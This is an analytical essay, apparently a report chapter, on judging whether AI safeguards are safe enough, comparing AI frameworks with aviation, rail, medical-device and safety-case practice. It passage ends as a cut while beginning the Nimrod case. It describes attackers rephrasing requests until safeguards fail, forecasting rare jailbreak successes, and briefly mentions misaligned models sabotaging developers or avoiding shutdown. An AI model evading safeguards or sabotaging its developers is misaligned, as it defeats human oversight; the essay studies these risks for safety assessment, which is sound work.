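Suppose a safeguard lets through one harmful request in 10,000. It has a 74% chance of blocking 3,000 random attempts in a row (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If it does, its developer could correctly claim, with 95% confidence, that the safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if people made a million similar attempts after release, about 100 would succeed. A failure rate that is acceptable for a reactor with rare emergencies can be far too high for a model that anyone can query repeatedly.

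Attackers also change the wording of a request until it works, then reuse or share it, so their requests are not a random sample. If one phrasing in 10,000 always gets past the safeguard and the rest never do, random testing gives the same failure rate as before, but anyone who finds that phrasing will succeed every time.

Developers also hire people to attack their safeguards. These testers may find the phrasing that random tests miss, but their attempts are not a random sample, so the formula can't turn their results into a failure probability. A developer can still report how many skilled people tried to break the safeguard, for how long, and what they found.

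Several layers of safeguards, like several versions of a program, can all fail on the same input. If one way of disguising a harmful request gets past every filter, the extra filters add no protection against it. A developer that claims a low failure rate for the combined layers should test them together, including with attacks designed to beat all of them.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

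Testers can avoid some of these limits with language models. A tester who knows the text of a harmful answer can calculate the probability that the model will produce it, even if the answer is far too rare to appear in repeated sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale than they had tested.

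Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. They found that when *n* is large, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q*(*n*) by roughly the same factor. They estimate this factor from the ten highest probabilities in a test and extend the trend to larger *n*.

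For example, suppose the top one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the top one in 1,000 has 1 in 100,000. The values of −ln *Q* are 13.8 and 11.5, so the factor is 0.83. Multiplying 11.5 by this factor twice gives 8.0 for the top one query in 100,000. That is a probability of about 1 in 3,000, more than 30 times the highest probability in the test.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then forecast the riskiest query in a large set from a much smaller set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model in that experiment, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72%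 for a simpler statistical method.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer using such a forecast as an acceptance criterion would need a wide safety margin.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The method's errors were smaller on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

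The method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while real models can receive billions of queries a day. They expect the trend to continue at that scale but could not check it. Butler and Finelli warned about the same kind of extrapolation, because a statistical model that fits failures common enough to observe may not fit much rarer ones.

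Two 2026 papers continue this work. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* proposes adapting methods that statistical physicists and computational chemists use to estimate the probability of very unlikely events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* presents a more efficient way to estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs, with the aim of guiding deployment decisions.

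*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplying their probabilities. For instance, nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give 1 in a billion, and a tester can measure each step with a modest number of samples. The paper also introduces a way to score estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety decisions.

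These methods can estimate probabilities that Butler and Finelli could not estimate by counting failures. But someone still has to choose which harmful output and kinds of prompt to consider, and an attacker may choose different ones.

### Judging the process instead

A test would take 340,000 years to produce a result, so aviation regulators instead check whether the developer followed a prescribed process. An industry committee wrote the first guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178, in 1982, and the current version, DO-178C, dates from the early 2010s. Regulators assess the software as part of the whole aircraft.

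DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to what could happen if it failed. Each level has a list of objectives, and the developer must meet some of them "with independence". Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, gives these numbers:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
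| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Some guides count 30 independent objectives at Level A. Independence means that the person who checks an item did not produce it, as the engineering software company Ansys explains. That person can be a colleague on the same project, so this requirement is weaker than requiring an assessor from outside the team. Regulators may also delegate some of their own checks to the manufacturer's employees, as the Federal Aviation Administration did for the Boeing 737 MAX.

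The process includes a rule for when to stop testing. Engineers write tests from the software's requirements, run them and check which parts of the code the tests did not reach. They can then add tests until the coverage is complete, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes. The software's level determines what counts as complete.

A line of code might allow reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled the lever. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test with both conditions true could be enough. At Level B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false, so engineers might add a test with both conditions false. If the programmer had mistakenly written "or" instead of "and", the software would pass both tests, even though it could allow reverse thrust in flight.

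Level A would catch this mistake because it requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers would have to test the lever with the wheels off the ground, and the wrong result would reveal the bug. A decision with ten separate conditions can take as few as 11 tests under MC/DC, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

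This rule is set before anyone sees the results, and an outsider can check whether a developer met it. But AI developers can't copy it directly, because a neural network runs nearly the same code for every prompt. A single harmless question could cover almost all of the code without testing how the model responds to a dangerous one.

### How much process evidence is worth

Meeting all 71 objectives in the aviation guidelines does not show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the guidelines don't claim that it does. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard, which gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting reliability because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

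Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators were requiring a tiny failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. A good development process would be strong evidence only if it had produced very reliable software many times before. If an assessor starts with no view and the process has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, its probability of succeeding next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of falling short. Few processes have even that record, because hardly anyone has measured whether past products met such strict targets.

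The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) agrees that a rigorous process "is not per se evidence of dependability". It cites a study of aircraft software certified at Levels A and B, which found no discernible difference in how many faults remained, some of them serious. Since MC/DC testing is the main difference between the levels, this suggests that the testing found few additional serious faults, at least in those programs. In a survey the report also cites, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did.

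Aviation's safety record is the best defence of the process. When the council reported, investigators had implicated software in only a handful of aircraft incidents, even though airliners had depended on it for decades. A process that left many catastrophic faults in the software would probably have produced a worse record.

That record is still not long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini's example of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years implies about 100 million flight-hours. If the software never failed catastrophically in that time, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3 in 100 million hours, 30 times the target. The aircraft would also have carried passengers while this evidence was being collected.

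The record also doesn't show which parts of the process work. The council thinks aviation's safety culture, with its close attention to detail and strong aversion to risk, deserves much of the credit. DO-178B, the version then in force, may have helped mostly by encouraging that culture. If so, an AI company that copied the paperwork without the culture might gain little.

Process evidence has done worse in computer security. Under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, evaluators check a product's security features and documents. Microsoft's Windows 2000 went through an evaluation that cost many millions of dollars. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even though it had not yet been evaluated. Microsoft credited other measures, such as automated code analysis and studying how attackers might get in. Two products are too few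 to generalize from, but the council found no evidence that certified products generally had fewer vulnerabilities. The council compared the scheme to judging a building's security by its door locks, when a burglar may look for an unguarded way in. Misuse of AI also involves an attacker, so it is closer to this case than to an aircraft accident.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested a more modest role for process evidence. Good practice mostly helps developers avoid and remove bugs, so evidence of it helps estimate the probability that a program has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 90%, the chance of a dangerous failure is at most 10%, however long the program runs. This reasoning might work for a small shutdown program but is much less plausible for a language model. Jones and colleagues found that many queries had a small chance of producing harmful output, including some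 that the model almost always refused.

Frontier AI safety frameworks also rely heavily on process, including required reports and internal reviews. Outsiders can check whether a company took these steps, and a company that takes them is more likely to notice a problem. But a company could take every step and still release a dangerous model.

The National Research Council recommends judging the product directly, with the burden of proof on the developer. Developers should state which properties they claim for the software, how reliable it will be and what they assume about its surroundings. They should then present evidence for these claims in an argument that someone else can assess, similar to a safety case. Testing is essential but rarely enough for a demanding claim, so developers also need to analyse the design and sometimes prove properties mathematically.

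The council admits that the evidence will be affordable only if the critical parts are small and simple. Frontier models are neither, but some of their safeguards could be. For example, a program that blocks all network access during testing is much easier to analyse than the model itself.

Even this approach does not determine how reliable the software must be. The council leaves that decision to each system's developers and buyers, while rail has numerical targets for some of its equipment.

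## Rail's acceptance rules and comparison with accepted systems

A company that wants to run a new train in Europe seldom has to prove from scratch that it is safe. It can accept a risk if a recognised code covers it or a similar system has already run safely. It has to estimate the risk itself only when neither applies. AI developers have also begun to argue from comparisons with other models, but those models have short histories, and some have never had a full safety assessment.

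### Three ways to accept a risk

The European Commission set the rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) and amended them in 2015. They apply to any change to the railway that could affect safety, such as a new signalling system or a different way of organising maintenance. The company behind the change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor and reverse the change. It must also take recent small changes to the same system into account, so it can't avoid an assessment by splitting a large change into pieces. If the proposer decides the change is not significant, it only has to justify that decision in writing.

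For a significant change, the company lists every hazard it can reasonably foresee, such as doors that open while the train is moving. It may set aside hazards whose risk is so small that further precautions would be unreasonable, as long as these hazards together contribute no more than a defined share of the overall risk. It must then show that the risk from each remaining hazard is acceptable, and it can do this in a different way for each one.

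The easiest route is to follow a code of practice. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the rail industry, or the company must justify it to an independent assessor. A company that follows such a code doesn't have to analyse the hazard further. If it departs from the code, it must show that its alternative is at least as safe.

The company can also compare its system with a reference system. The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must also be similar to those of the new system. Where the two systems differ, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe or add further protection.

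If no code or reference system covers a hazard, the company estimates how often it would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then compares the result with criteria based on EU or national rules. The estimate can be in numbers or words. Minor changes to its assumptions must not significantly change the resulting safety requirements. This condition would be hard to meet for many estimates of AI risk. In the earlier example of repeated tests, the result depended heavily on the assumed share of unsafe models, and nobody knows the true share.

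The regulation also contains a stopping rule. The assessment ends when the company has shown that the system meets every safety requirement and that there are no more reasonably foreseeable hazards to consider. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework defines an end point this clearly, although people can still disagree about what is foreseeable.

### One failure in a billion hours

For electronic equipment, the regulation gives numerical targets that a company can use when it estimates a risk. They apply to functions whose failure could lead directly to a fatal accident, meaning that nothing else has to go wrong first. If the accident would typically affect a large number of people and cause multiple deaths, the failure should happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. If it would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million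 hours.

A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates 5 million operating hours annually. If one function fails once in a billion hours, it will fail somewhere in the fleet about once in 200 years (5 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.005 a year). Over a service life of 30 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 14%. A function that only just meets the less demanding target will fail about once every two years.

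These targets apply to each function separately. If every train had 50 functions that only just met the stricter target, the fleet would have a potentially catastrophic failure about every four years. The regulation therefore forbids using the targets as a limit for a country's whole railway. In 2015 the European Commission renamed them from "risk acceptance criteria" to "harmonised design targets" to distinguish the risk that equipment creates from the risk of running a railway.

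Testing alone can't show that equipment fails so rarely, as the aviation figures in the previous section showed. The European Commission also requires recognised quality processes to control design errors, which recur whenever the same conditions do. Companies may use a less demanding target if other barriers compensate for it, and a member state may demand a stricter one to maintain its existing level of safety.

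At the same rate of one failure per billion hours, an AI model with a million copies running day and night would fail about nine times a year, because the copies would accumulate about 8.8 billion hours. An AI developer that adopted a target per hour of use would also need a limit on total harm, or would have to tighten the target as use grew.

### When the assessor disagrees

The company usually appoints its own assessor, who examines how it managed the risks and whether the results are suitable. The assessor may work for the same organisation but must normally have accreditation or official recognition, which requires competence and independence. The assessor can't tell the company which of the three routes to use.

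If the assessor finds a problem, the company decides whether and how to act on it, but must document and justify any disagreement with the assessor's report. The company then signs a declaration, which the assessor can't veto, that it has brought all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level.

New vehicles and other major parts of the railway also need authorisation from a public authority. Under the 2015 text, the national safety authority must accept the company's declaration when it makes this decision. It may not request more checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. (Since 2019 the EU Agency for Railways has authorised many vehicles itself, especially those that cross borders.)

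The company therefore carries the burden of proof until it signs the declaration, after which an authority that wants more evidence carries it. This prevents authorities from asking for endless extra studies, but it relies heavily on the assessor having done a good job. If the assessor objected, the authority can at least start from the written disagreement when looking for a substantial risk.

Anthropic has a weaker version of this safeguard. The officials who approve a Risk Report must see the internal criticism of it, but they don't have to explain in writing why they rejected any of it. Adding that requirement would take little work and would not give the critics a veto.

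### How Britain, France and Germany set the limit

Before the EU harmonised the procedure, European countries had different ideas of how safe a railway should be. The European rail standard EN 50126 describes three of these ideas.

Britain requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In later guidance, the Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, companies must keep adding precautions until the next one would be grossly disproportionate.

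The French rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. The rule sets no fixed numerical limit, because the existing system's level of safety is the limit. Since the comparison is overall, a new system can be worse on one hazard if it makes up for this on others.

Germany's rule starts from the death rate of people aged 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die. The standard puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than 5% to it, which limits each person's added risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year. The 5% reflects an assumption that people are exposed to about 20 such systems. The limit is stricter if a single accident could kill more than about 100 people.

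The three rules can give different answers about the same system. Suppose a new signalling system exposes each of 100,000 regular passengers to a 1 in 200,000 chance of death a year, and the chance under the system it replaces was 1 in 300,000. The new system passes the German rule, since its risk is half the limit, but fails the French one, since it is riskier than the old system. Under the British rule, the answer depends on what else the company could do. If another precaution would halve the risk, it would prevent one death every four years. At a value of £2 million per death prevented, roughly the figure British officials use, the precaution is worth £500,000 a year. The company would have to install it if it cost £600,000 a year, but could refuse if it cost £10 million a year.

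Each rule contains a value judgement that engineers can't settle. The British rule puts a price on preventing a death and allows more risk when safety is expensive. The French rule rests on the assumption that the public should keep accepting the level of risk it accepted before, although the standard tightens as systems improve. Cost plays no part in the German rule, so it doesn't require even a cheap precaution once the risk is under the limit. That limit is also based on an old death rate among children of 2 in 10,000. The rate is now well below that, so a limit based on current rates would be lower.

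A limit on each person's risk can also permit a very large number of deaths. If an AI system exposed all 8 billion people to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, about 80,000 people would die each year on average. Germany's stricter treatment of large accidents partly addresses this problem, but it was designed for trains.

### How comparisons between medical devices drift

The United States has used comparison for most medium-risk medical devices since 1976. Instead of going through the approval process for high-risk devices, a manufacturer can show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (the predicate). Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as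 safe and effective as the predicate.

The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparison with an earlier device. Some of these chains of comparisons go back to devices sold before the 1976 law took effect, whose manufacturers had usually never had to show that the devices were safe.

Small differences can add up when each new device is compared with the one before it. In the invented heart valve trial, the complication rate was 10% and the margin was 5 points. Suppose each new valve is 4 points worse than the last, and each manufacturer runs a trial large enough to show that the difference is within the margin. After four generations, the complication rate is 26%, although every valve has passed. Statisticians call this biocreep. Device clearance allows even more of it, because most applications contain no clinical trial.

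One of the best-documented cases is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades. Some of the early metal hips among them had gone out of use because too many failed. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. In data from England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

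In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the clearance system and concluded that it generally can't establish that a device is safe and effective, because it only compares the device with others that may never have been properly assessed. The committee did not find that cleared devices were generally dangerous, and millions of patients have used them without trouble. It recommended that the FDA replace the system rather than repair it, but the FDA kept it.

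### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk.

A model can become a reference if it has completed the Code's full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model can also qualify if it was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025. This resembles the treatment of medical devices from before 1976, since the developer may never have assessed the model to the Code's standard. In either case, the developer making the comparison must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Having no such grounds is weaker than having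 evidence of safety, particularly when few people have looked for problems.

To use the comparison, the developer must meet three conditions:

- It does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
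- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

It must also allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

A developer that meets these conditions does not have to let outside evaluators test the model for that risk before release or give them free access to it afterwards. It may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

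The provision makes most sense for a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for Sonnet and Haiku. This is sensible, because testing the strongest model thoroughly is probably more useful than repeating the work on weaker ones.

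The comparison is less reliable for a new model near the frontier. If a benchmark is so easy that both models score 99%, it can't show whether the new one is much better at harder tasks. Anthropic's tests for automated research also became too easy. To notice that the new model is more capable, a developer would need a test that the reference model clearly fails.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does more than US device law to prevent drift. The developer must know a reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, which in practice rules out most competitors' closed models. The Code also appears to prevent long chains of comparison. A new reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped part of it should not qualify. But this isn't explicit in the text, and a developer might argue that such a model had completed every step that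 applied. The AI Office could prevent that by requiring every comparison to be with a fully assessed model.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. In the meantime, the newer model can stay on the market unless its own risks prove unacceptable. Six months is a long time if the reference lost its status because somebody found a serious danger that both models share.

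The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, so it is mostly reasonable that the exemption does not require anyone to show that the downloadable model is safe. But a model that is weaker overall might still be better at one dangerous task, so the exemption would work better if developers compared the models' abilities for each risk.

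### When a competitor's model lowers the standard

Developers' own frameworks use comparison differently. They let a competitor's conduct affect how much protection a developer's model needs, even if nobody has found the competitor's model safe.

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other company's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

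Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 61% and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI could plausibly argue that little would change because attackers could already use the competitor's model. The requirement to stay more protective prevents OpenAI's safeguards from falling below those of the least careful company, but if every other developer had the same rule, one careless company could lead them all to weaken their safeguards almost to its level.

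These conditions apply only when OpenAI formally adjusts its requirements. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public announcement in that case. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore influence an approval without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements.

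OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is less sensitive to competitors because it compares the help a model gives with that of tools available in 2021. Another company's release can't make a model count as less dangerous under this threshold, but it can reduce the protection OpenAI requires for the model. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework, which Constantin reported, may change these rules.

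Anthropic allows marginal risk arguments, which its policy defines by comparison with the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose.

If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge when it considers that risk significant. This is an advantage over a framework that reports only the comparison, because readers can see when Anthropic considers a model dangerous even if it also argues that the model adds little danger.

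Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standard. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own models if necessary. This promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that case. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not commit to a delay.

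### Comparing with a model nobody has shown to be safe

A comparison can show that a new system is no worse than an old one, but not that either is acceptable, so rail engineers need a reference system that has already proved safe in use.

AI models rarely meet that condition. A model may be on the market for only a few months before a better one replaces it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, six months without a catastrophe would on its own give only even odds of another six months without one. Widespread use during those months would add evidence about common failures, but much less about an attack that only a few people would attempt.

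The other conditions for a reference system are also difficult to meet. A new model may have functions that the old one lacked, such as controlling a computer for days without help, and its users may connect it to different tools. The environment also changes, because attackers learn which methods work. A developer could limit the comparison to one ability and one form of access, but would then need other evidence for everything that had changed.

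Trains and AI models also differ in what happens to the old system. A new train usually replaces an old one, so if it is equally safe, the total risk stays about the same. A new AI model often joins many others that remain available, so it can add to the total risk even if it is as safe as they are. Suppose a determined attacker has a 10% chance of success against each of two models, and these chances are independent. Releasing the second model alongside the first raises the attacker's chance of succeeding against at least one of them from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9²).

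If the first model instead helps every attacker, the second adds nothing to that risk. Marginal risk arguments are therefore strongest when a competitor's model already gives attackers reliable access to the same help. They are much weaker for misaligned models, because an AI system that might sabotage its developer's work creates a danger inside that company whether or not a similar system exists elsewhere.

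Comparison is still useful for detecting an increase in risk. If a new model is better than its predecessor at planning a biological attack, its developer has good reason to investigate even if nobody knows the absolute risk of either model. A comparison that finds no increase should count for much less, unless someone has separately shown that the older model was acceptable.

### Added risk and the shared excuse

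The best defence of marginal risk arguments is that a developer can control only the risk it adds. If a company withdraws its model and all its users move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, the public may be in more danger than before. Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite with a similar argument.

Suppose five developers each impose an independent 2% yearly risk of a catastrophe. The total yearly risk is about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If one developer stopped and the others continued unchanged, the total would fall to about 7.8%. Each company could therefore truthfully tell the public that it added less than 2 percentage points to the total. If all five relied on that argument, none would stop, even if everyone agreed that 9.6% was far too high.

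Judging a developer by marginal risk also gives a perverse result, because its argument for continuing gets stronger as its competitors become more dangerous, even if its own conduct stays the same. If competitors together impose a risk *R* and the developer's own risk is *r*, the developer adds *r*(1 − *R*) to the total. A company with a 2% risk adds about 2 percentage points when its competitors are almost perfectly safe, but only 1 percentage point when they impose a 50% risk.

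The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition is meant to limit the argument, but each company's risk looks unavoidable only to outsiders. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can order the other to stop, so each can treat the other's models as fixed. In fact, developers respond to each other. A new release may push competitors to move faster, while a delay may make it easier for them to wait. A marginal risk calculation that leaves out these responses will usually understate or overstate the developer's contribution, and a company that wants to proceed has a reason to favour the lower estimate.

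Germany's mortality rule suggests a way to divide responsibility. It gives each technical system a fixed share of the total risk, so a railway can't take more risk because other technologies are dangerous. If society accepted a 0.5% yearly risk from frontier AI and there were five developers, each could be allotted about 0.1%. A company that imposed a 2% risk would then impose 20 times its share, whatever its competitors did. But somebody would have to set the total, divide it among the companies and estimate each one's risk. Until some body has the power to do this, a developer that keeps to its share bears the full commercial loss, while its competitors can continue to justify their risks by citing one another.

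## Written safety arguments

Capability tests, trials, failure counts and comparisons each address part of whether an AI system is safe enough. A safety case combines them in a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the method emerged in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics there argued that fixed design rules did not lead companies to assess their systems' safety comprehensively.

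### A small example

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical argument about cyberattacks. Part of the argument is that if attackers find a new way to use an AI model, the developer will notice and take the model offline within seven days. The table simplifies that part and adds invented time limits for each step.

| Part of the argument | Content |
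|---|---|
| Claim | The developer detects a new type of attack and takes the model offline within 7 days |
| Sub-claim 1 | Monitoring detects the attack within 3 days |
| Sub-claim 2 | Staff revise the safety case within 3 more days |
| Sub-claim 3 | An emergency procedure takes the model offline within 1 more day |
| Evidence for sub-claim 3 | The procedure worked in a test |
| Assumption joining the evidence to sub-claim 3 | The test resembled a real emergency |
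| Assumption joining the sub-claims to the claim | Each step starts as soon as the previous one ends |

The assumptions are easy to overlook. For example, every step could meet its time limit and the whole response could still take two weeks if nobody started revising the safety case until a manager returned from holiday. Barrett and colleagues want developers to write such assumptions down so that reviewers can question them. In their example, a reviewer has evidence that staff would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure, which casts doubt on the test.

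The seven-day limit needs its own justification. The wider argument is that an attack using AI would not cause more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, because no new type of attack has done so before. This inference is weak because the earlier attackers did not have the AI model. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their example is a strong argument, but its structure shows readers where they might disagree.

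### Why confidence is hard to add up

The argument in the table depends on five premises: the first two sub-claims, the test result and the two assumptions. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A reader could find every premise convincing even though there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one is false.

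But premises are rarely independent. A crisis that overwhelms the monitoring team may also delay the staff who revise the safety case. If nobody knows how the five premises are related, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 75%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if all five always fail together.

An argument that needs all its premises is therefore somewhat stronger when they tend to fail together. But if a developer offers two arguments and needs only one to succeed, a tendency to fail together weakens the case, because a shared flaw can defeat both arguments, just as it can defeat several layers of safeguards.

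Barrett and colleagues calculated how certain each premise would have to be in a fragment of a safety case with seven premises. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each premise, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added the doubts (7 × 0.7% is about 5%). A full safety case might have 100 premises, each of which would need about 99.95% confidence. Few judgements about how people will use or attack an AI model can be that certain.

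Many safety engineers distrust such totals altogether. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that people who propose numerical methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records. Some of the methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is ready. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

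One difficulty is obtaining the starting numbers. Barrett and colleagues propose asking several language models to act as a panel of experts and estimate each probability. Another team could repeat the exercise and check the reasoning, which is harder with human experts. But repeating the exercise can produce the same wrong estimate, and it is awkward to rely on language models to judge whether a language model is safe.

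A developer can still use numbers to find the weakest premise. If raising confidence in one premise from 80% to 95% would improve the whole argument more than any other change, that premise is a good one to work on next. This is a much more modest use of numbers than treating 95% as a pass mark.

### Looking for ways the argument could fail

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby rely mainly on a different method, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers first build an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises, by strict logic where possible. They then search for defeaters, meaning reasons the argument could fail, and try to answer them. Finally, they record the remaining doubts and decide whether these are acceptable.

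Barrett and colleagues describe three types of defeater. The first directly contradicts a claim. In the seven-day example, a drill in which the shutdown took four days would contradict sub-claim 3. The second casts doubt on the evidence, as an incomplete test log would. The third undermines the step from evidence to claim. Even with a perfect log, a good result would show little about how staff would handle an unexpected emergency if they knew the date of the test in advance.

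Bloomfield and Rushby's stopping rule is that work on the safety argument ends when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This fits AI better than a fixed number of tests, because a new way for a model to cause harm reopens the case however many tests the model has passed. The rule is weaker if the developer decides which doubts are credible, because a team in a hurry can dismiss doubts to finish early.

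Counting the defeaters doesn't solve this problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of defeaters resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. Confidence should rise as a team resolves more, but the score doesn't show by how much, and the one left unresolved may matter more than the other nine. A team can also improve its score by listing objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that authors record why they dismissed each objection, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

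Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities only after they have judged an argument sound, and mostly to compare versions of it. They give little weight to the overall figure. They also measure how much a piece of evidence changes an assessor's mind. If an assessor was 90% sure of a claim before a test and 91% sure afterwards, the test contributed very little, even though 91% looks impressive. A safety case for a British military aircraft contained a mistake of this kind, with fatal results.

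### The Nimrod

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009, concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct, a risk created by a decades-old design fault.

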